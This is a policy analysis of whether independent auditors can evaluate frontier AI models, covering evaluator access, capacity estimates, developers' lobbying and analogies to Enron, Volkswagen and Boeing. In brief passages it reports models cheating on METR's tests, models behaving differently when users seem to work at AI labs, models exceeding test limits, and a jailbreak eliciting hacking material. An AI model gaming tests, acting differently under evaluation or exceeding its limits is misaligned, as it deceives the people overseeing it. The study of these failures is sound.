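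None of these assessments compares outsiders with the developer's own team on equal terms, which would be needed to show that outsiders lack the skill. The closest evidence is a case in which access to data changed. Mowshowitz explains that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, but data on its unreleased models made that argument untenable. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders without the internal data did reach a lower estimate, but more skill would not have given them that data.

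| What was short | Example | Would a more skilled team have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The reported refusals to give AISI new models | No |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence | No |
| Time | Less than a week for Apollo Research and AISI to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partly, since experts waste less of it |
| Computing power | AISI's hacking exercises, where models were still improving at the token limit | Only a little |
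| Money | Evaluators who rely on free tokens from developers | No |
| Methods | Models that behave differently depending on the user | Perhaps, but developers have the same problem |
| Skill | The AISI test that reached a real person | Probably |

Several of these shortages have a common cause. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or pays for them, so the developer controls the terms. Some developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times. Limits on time and information then cast doubt on the evaluators' methods and findings. A critic may be right that a rushed test was poor, but the cause may be the developer's terms rather than the evaluators' incompetence.

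### What more than 100 experts asked for

On 18 September 2026, researchers and heads of evaluation organisations published an open letter about outside checks on AI, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The signatories welcomed developers' calls for embedded evaluators and set five minimum conditions for such evaluations to be credible. Some press coverage presented the letter as an explanation of why experts cannot verify that AI is safe, which is a stronger claim than the letter makes.

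Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Evaluators should be open about their methods and results. Companies should have a limited time to make redactions, and should redact only to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property. They should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.

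Only the second of these obstacles is mainly about expertise. If the signatories had thought that outsiders lacked the skill, they would presumably have asked for training or a delay, but they said that *all* frontier companies should embed evaluators. Many signatories run or work for evaluation bodies and could gain from this, so their confidence in the profession is weaker evidence than their list of obstacles.

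METR's work at Anthropic was under way when the letter appeared and only partly met the conditions. METR took no payment and disclosed its terms, but it was a single organisation without unrestricted access to internal systems, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact. METR also noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies, the kind of pressure the fourth condition should remove.

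The letter also mentions AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for outside evaluations, and says that some evaluators have begun to use it. AI Evaluator Forum cites METR's pilot with the four developers as one example. AEF-1 partly answers the complaint that no standards exist, but it deals with matters such as independence and access. An evaluator could follow it faithfully and still choose a bad test.

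Others doubt that these evaluators are as independent as the letter requires. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names at several of the Forum's twelve member organisations, as well as close ties to AI companies and to charities linked to effective altruism. Page Hedley, who runs one of the members, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. This evidence also slightly weakens the claim that outsiders have no experience of AI companies, although a policy adviser does not train models.

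Embedding evaluators in a company gives them access that makes them better informed, but it could also strengthen these ties and make the evaluators more lenient. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

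### Four levels of assurance

People who argue about whether outsiders can verify safety often have different degrees of certainty in mind. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences explicit. Readers can have more confidence in an audit's conclusions at higher levels.

AAL-1 matches the best auditing practice at the time the paper was written, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risk across the whole organisation. At the two highest levels, auditors would take still less for granted, and an AAL-4 audit could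 rule out the possibility that the company had deceived its auditors about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet "technically and organizationally feasible". They want more audits, which makes this a strong admission, and it supports the standards form of the objection. Nobody in 2026 could meet a legal requirement for proof against deception.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. But METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

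Its 2026 work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, since the team interviewed staff and used extensive internal data. But the work focused on one risk, and the team still depended on the company's records.

Reaching the top levels requires a way to verify a company's claims without trusting the company. That method is still missing, so hiring better auditors would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, governments and philanthropists fund research on this and test the results in pilot audits. Experience of training frontier models might help with the research but would not solve the problem by itself, because even a developer's own engineers cannot prove to a sceptical public that the company is not hiding something.

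These limits don't rule out the audits lawmakers have required so far. The Illinois auditor mostly has to report whether a company followed its own framework, using documents the company must provide. A dishonest company might fool the auditor, as they sometimes fool accountants. But the audit would still catch careless companies, and would force dishonest ones to forge records and lie to an investigator.

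### What companies did with the findings

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which examines how often companies have publicly responded to outside evaluations. The response rate bears on whether outside evaluators are competent, because developers would be right to ignore them if their results were mostly worthless.

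Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard. They used developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard.

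Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a possible safety hazard | 211 |
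| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a qualifying public response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing about the findings, assuming that the researchers found all the public responses. A developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies may prefer to keep quiet about security flaws in particular.

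Governments rarely acted either. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

The 211 findings are more relevant to the competence objection than the 86%. They suggest that outsiders regularly discover things that matter by the developers' own standards. But the researchers judged which findings were serious, and a finding that looks serious can still be wrong. Some companies may have stayed silent because they thought a test was poor. Those companies could have published their reasons, which would have been much better evidence for the objection than general remarks about an immature field.

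Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the September letter, so he has a known position in this debate. He and his co-authors conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Their figures fit that conclusion but don't show how much a legal duty would change.

### How many evaluators would be enough?

METR's work at Anthropic makes it possible to replace some of the guesswork about capacity with a real number. Two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks comes to:

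2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks for one assessment

The number of developers is less certain, but six to 12 is a reasonable range. Six companies signed the White House accord, and Homewood and colleagues counted 12 with published safety frameworks in May 2025. AnIntent expects the Illinois law to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others.

The estimate also assumes that each evaluator works 45 weeks a year and that every assessment takes as much effort as METR's. It treats a full evaluation as four separate assessments, one for each risk on the EU code's list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

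| What a law might require | Developers | Assessments per developer each year | Person-weeks | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment a year | 6 | 1 | 165 | 4 |
| All four risks once a year | 12 | 4 | 1,320 | 29 |
| All four risks three times a year | 12 | 12 | 3,960 | 88 |

No similarly good figure exists for the number of qualified staff, but the size of the field gives a rough idea. If each of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members could spare one team the size of METR's, there would be 30 evaluators, just enough for the second row and about a third of what the last row requires. This estimate is optimistic in counting members that do mainly policy work, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, but it leaves out AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and the accounting and security firms.

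The capacity objection is therefore weak against a yearly requirement but much stronger against repeated testing of every major release. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings about a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, which is a good reason to test often. Lawmakers could start with yearly assessments and require them more often as the auditing field grows.

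The number of people per assessment could easily be wrong. METR mostly analysed data that Anthropic already had. Measuring whether a model helps with a biological attack would take biologists, new experiments and probably more time, and those biologists could not do the work of cybersecurity experts. If Chiodo is right that an audit team must match the development team role for role, 2.5 people are far too few. At four times the effort per assessment, the second row would require about 117 people instead of 29, and the Forum's hypothetical 30 would be badly overstretched.

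By contrast, the Illinois audits need far fewer technical staff than the table shows, because they consist mostly of checking records. One or two specialists per developer, working with accountants for part of the year, might be enough.

Job offers from AI developers can also disrupt teams this small. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

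## Whether the objection is self-serving: the arguments and four tests

Many of the people who told lawmakers that qualified auditors were scarce represented the companies those auditors would have examined. Critics of the industry doubt this is a coincidence. Tech Policy Press, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that companies racing to release products "also decide whether their systems are safe". The claim that few outsiders are qualified is useful to a company that wants to keep making that decision itself.

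### How developers could cause the shortage they cite

An outside audit costs a developer money, can delay a release and may turn up something embarrassing or illegal. Anthropic told California in July 2024 that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". In the same letter, it doubted the state's expertise.

Developers also decide how much practice outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues describe "crushingly low" limits on how many requests evaluators can send, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that change partway through a test. Evaluators usually get a few weeks at most and a fraction of the developer's computing budget. Teams working under these conditions learn slowly and produce results that are easy to criticize. If lawmakers then drop a mandate because outside tests are poor, developers have no obligation to improve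 the conditions.

Developers also employ most of the people who could do the work. According to an argument for independent verification in Fortune (2026), most frontier safety expertise is "inside the companies building the models". Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while AISI reports more than 100 technical staff.

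Public bodies struggle to compete for experts. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for a federal AI law line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expected hiring experts to strain that budget more than running tests, because developers want the same people.

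The critics have a stronger case about access than about hiring. Developers hire experts to build and test models, and nobody has shown that they do so to keep those experts away from auditors. Developers also train people who later leave, and Khan thinks a credible evaluator has to recruit former lab employees. But a developer could raise an evaluator's request limit or extend a test by two weeks at any time, without waiting for anyone to train more experts.

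### Why the objection may still be right

AI developers who say outside auditors cannot competently test frontier models have an obvious stake in the debate, but their claim may still be true.

Several people who do not sell AI models have made similar complaints about AI. Khan writes that a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Academics at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* asked for standardised methods and legal protection for evaluators. In the August 2024 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress wrote that AI safety researchers disagreed even about definitions. Brundage and colleagues concede that outside organisations could not meet the demand if every developer asked for the highest level of assurance, though they think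 these organisations could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels.

Bad audits can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which required audits but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An audit law for frontier models could fail in the same way, though they are very different from hiring software. Brundage and colleagues expect a rigorous audit to help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care. A lenient audit might do the same for a careless developer.

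A selfish company might prefer a weak audit to none, and established developers could also gain from a strict one. Khan compares the audit and testing requirements in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that start-ups would have to pass, and the largest companies can most easily afford to comply. Evaluators would gain customers from a mandate. Anyone who dismisses the competence objection because of who makes it would therefore have to dismiss much of the case for audits as well.

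### How much weight a claim deserves

Motive does not decide whether auditors are scarce, but it affects how much a lawmaker learns from hearing someone say so. Suppose a lawmaker starts out thinking that the chance of a serious shortage is 50%. A developer that dislikes audits would complain of a shortage 90% of the time if there was one, and 80% of the time if there wasn't. After hearing the complaint, the lawmaker should put the chance at:

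(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Now suppose the complaint comes from an evaluator that would profit from a mandate. It would admit to a shortage 60% of the time if there was one, but only 10% of the time if there wasn't:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

These figures are invented, but they show why the same statement is stronger evidence when it comes from Brundage and colleagues than from a trade association. The developer's complaint barely changes the estimate because the developer would probably have made it whether or not it was true.

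Evidence can make up for a suspect motive. For example, the replies to a public call for evaluators would be informative whatever result the developer hoped for.

A company's behaviour can also show how seriously to take its complaint. A company that really worried about the supply of auditors would describe them to lawmakers much as it does in its own safety reports. It would suggest ways to train more of them and give them the access they need to improve, and its opposition would soften if lawmakers delayed the mandate. A company that only wanted to avoid audits would have little reason to do any of this.

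### Praise in system cards, scarcity in lobbying

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often cite outside evaluators' findings but vary widely in how much they disclose. Some name the evaluators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have sometimes published further details of the work. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. Many cards leave out the methods, so readers can't tell how capable the evaluators were or how long they spent testing the model.

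Leaving out the names may even make the shortage worse, because other companies can't hire evaluators they have never heard of.

OpenAI has praised outsiders' work. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR tested GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tests, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. AISI found one attack that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material in response to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by AISI and CAISI with "concrete improvements in our systems". In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called independent testing important when it disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of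 tests at two outside partners.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's 2024 statement to California that government had too few experts. A company can think that METR is excellent and also that there are too few evaluators like it. It would contradict itself if it praised evaluators in its system cards and told lawmakers that outsiders could not do the work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said that in its letters on SB 1047.

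Microsoft told the German government that expert assessors were few. That is compatible with the position of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Microsoft founded with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a report on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that assessors can offer "fresh perspectives" on a model's safety, but it also called the field "relatively nascent" and wrote that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a subject such as biology "remain scarce".

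Trade groups don't publish system cards, though some of their members do. Chamber of Progress argued in May 2026 that the Illinois audits were premature without certified auditors. About two months earlier, METR had finished its assessment inside Google, one of the group's partners. The group could correctly reply that METR is an evaluator with little experience of compliance audits. But a lack of certified auditors is a much narrower complaint than NetChoice's "non-existent auditors", and lawmakers might easily have confused the two.

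### Plans to train more auditors

People who agree that there is a shortage of assessors can draw opposite conclusions from it. A think tank called interface asked the EU and its member states to fund grants and competitions so that supply would keep up with demand. NetChoice asked Illinois to remove the audit requirement.

OpenAI's record improved a good deal between 2024 and 2026. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed that large developers hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI would certify assessors and give grants to new assessment organisations and academic centres. It would also be able to hire technical staff quickly and bring in industry researchers on temporary postings.

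Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. This should make lawmakers cautious, because a shortage of evaluators would then benefit the developer, as under the EU's code. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

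Anthropic's 2024 letter had no plan for training auditors, but by June 2026 the company was asking government to help increase the supply of evaluators. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* notes that Anthropic would also let the government stop a model that failed an outside assessment, and that OpenAI's plan goes the least far of those the paper compares. Fathom promotes independent verification bodies, so it is not neutral. If models needed clearance before release, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want enough evaluators.

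Microsoft's paper on the EU code offered alternatives to mandatory evaluation but no plan to produce more evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum did propose accreditation and training for people who know both AI and a specialist field. But its report does not cover audits required by law, and it describes developers choosing when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look. Microsoft also belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed California's register of auditors.

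The trade groups have the weakest record here. They asked for international standards, certified professionals or a feasibility study, usually without saying who should do the work or by when.

Khan argues that the government could also get around the shortage by doing the assessments itself, which might be faster and would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, as with FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, but there are only about five frontier developers. The government would still have to find the experts. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can match private salaries, but AISI's 100 or so technical staff would be plenty for five companies.

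### Access that would let outsiders improve

OpenAI writes that since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have had access to its models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. It also shares advice on elicitation and asks evaluators to run at least one test through Codex, its coding agent, so that they don't rely only on a basic setup. In the hypothetical hacking test, such help could close much of the gap between the outside evaluators and the developer.

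Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators still rarely saw models' reasoning, and that some developers had shared fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind each answer. OpenAI therefore probably gave access to its models' reasoning to only a few favoured evaluators. That access helps METR and Apollo Research improve, but does little for a new team that might otherwise enter the field.

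Anthropic has gone further by letting METR staff work inside the company, though it removed much of the evidence they found most useful. In September 2026, both companies reportedly declined to give AISI their new models. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to drop whistleblower protection for developers' contractors because the wording seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. The complaint about the drafting was fair, but deleting the protection would also have removed it from outside testers working under contract.

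Microsoft tried to narrow the access that the EU code would require. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That limit is sensible for model weights, which a thief could use to copy the model. It is harder to justify for test logs and internal reports, because an evaluator often can't tell which of these matter without reading them.

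Trade groups have no models to share, but they can lobby over what auditors may see, as the Business Software Alliance did over trade secrets in SB 53.

### What happened when lawmakers offered more time

If the problem is a shortage of auditors, opposition should weaken when lawmakers delay a mandate or excuse companies that can't find an auditor. A voluntary scheme is a less useful test, because a company that simply disliked audits could accept a scheme it was free to ignore.

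Anthropic and OpenAI both do well here. Anthropic proposed that developers engage an evaluator within six months of a federal law, much sooner than Illinois requires. OpenAI backed the Illinois audits and has since written that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

OpenAI's plan could undermine the audits the company supports, because the federal law would override state laws on the same risks, including the Illinois audit requirement. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws well before CAISI had certified anyone, leaving a period with no working audit requirement. OpenAI could remove the doubt by agreeing that state audits should continue until federal ones are running.

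Microsoft still wanted outside assessment to be optional after the drafters of the EU's code had allowed for a shortage of assessors. It later signed the code, according to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing audit laws. Signing was voluntary, so Microsoft evidently found the final version tolerable.

The trade groups hardly changed their positions. The Business Software Alliance opposed audits that would have begun in 2030, and NetChoice and CCIA opposed audits beginning in 2028.

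| | Do praise and lobbying conflict? | Has it proposed a way to build capacity? | Does it offer outsiders useful access? | Does its position soften with delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Not in 2024; yes in 2026 | Yes, more than others, but with heavy redactions | Yes; it now wants a mandate within months |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, in 2026 | Yes, for a few evaluators | Yes, but it wants federal law to override state audits |
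| Microsoft | No | Only through the Frontier Model Forum | It tried to narrow the EU's access rules | No, though it later signed the code |
| Trade groups | Some members use evaluators while their groups call auditors non-existent or uncertified | Mostly no | They have no models; some opposed wide access for auditors | No |

At least since 2026, the charge of self-interest has fit the trade groups best and Anthropic least. Self-interest need not explain all of the difference, because a trade association speaks for many companies and may adopt a position that its most reluctant members can accept. OpenAI, for example, belongs to the Business Software Alliance but welcomed California laws that the group had opposed. When a trade group says that auditors don't exist, lawmakers could ask which of its members agree and whether any of them have hired one.

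Even a group with a poor record can make a good point. Anyone who reads the Illinois act can confirm NetChoice's complaint that the state made nobody responsible for audit standards, so that complaint deserves a lot of weight. NetChoice's remark about non-existent auditors deserves little without evidence.

### Auditors who had the skill and failed

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The audit's failure had little to do with a lack of trained accountants. Brundage and colleagues point out that Enron paid the firm about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm risked losing a valuable client if it was strict.

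Before 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised one another. That year Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted consulting for audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects audits, sets standards and can punish firms. The act reduced some conflicts of interest, but the board's inspectors still complain of careless work and box-ticking, and clients still choose and pay their auditors.

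Financial auditors had professional exams and agreed accounting rules long before 2002. The new board added the power to reopen an auditor's files. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those accounting rules, so an oversight board for AI auditors would have to help write the standards as well as enforce them.

The small number of developers creates another difficulty. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. A specialist firm that audited six frontier developers for equal fees would get this share from each:

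1 / 6 ≈ 17%

An auditor would need seven equal clients to keep each one under 15% of its income, and ten to keep each one from exceeding 10%. Large accounting firms would have no trouble, because they have thousands of other clients. Small evaluation bodies would find it harder, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many of them are already vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess.

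### A car that recognised the test

Official emissions tests took place in laboratories and followed a predictable routine. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the routine and cut emissions during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to results published in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and the EU introduced on-road tests two years later.

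*AI Audits* cites this scandal as evidence that independent checks work better than a company's own certification. The scandal partly supports that claim, but an independent laboratory running the same predictable test would also have been fooled. The university team succeeded because it used a different method. Its success also counts against the idea that only a manufacturer's engineers can find a fault in its product, since the team had no part in building Volkswagen's cars.

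AI evaluators have a similar problem, since models can behave differently when the user appears to work at an AI lab. But evaluators can't copy the solution exactly, because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas anyone can rent a car. They also have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, like the grams used to measure exhaust.

### An inspector that relied on the manufacturer

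Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator accepts that the manufacturer knows best. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that these employees certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees doing this work felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting a safety problem. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

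These employees had the technical knowledge that critics say outside AI auditors lack, but managers often overruled experts who raised concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

The comparison has limits. CAISI can't stop a release the way the FAA can ground an aircraft, and frontier AI has nothing like the century of investigated accidents that American aviation regulators can learn from. An AI regulator without its own experts would therefore find it even harder to notice when a developer's engineers were wrong or under pressure.
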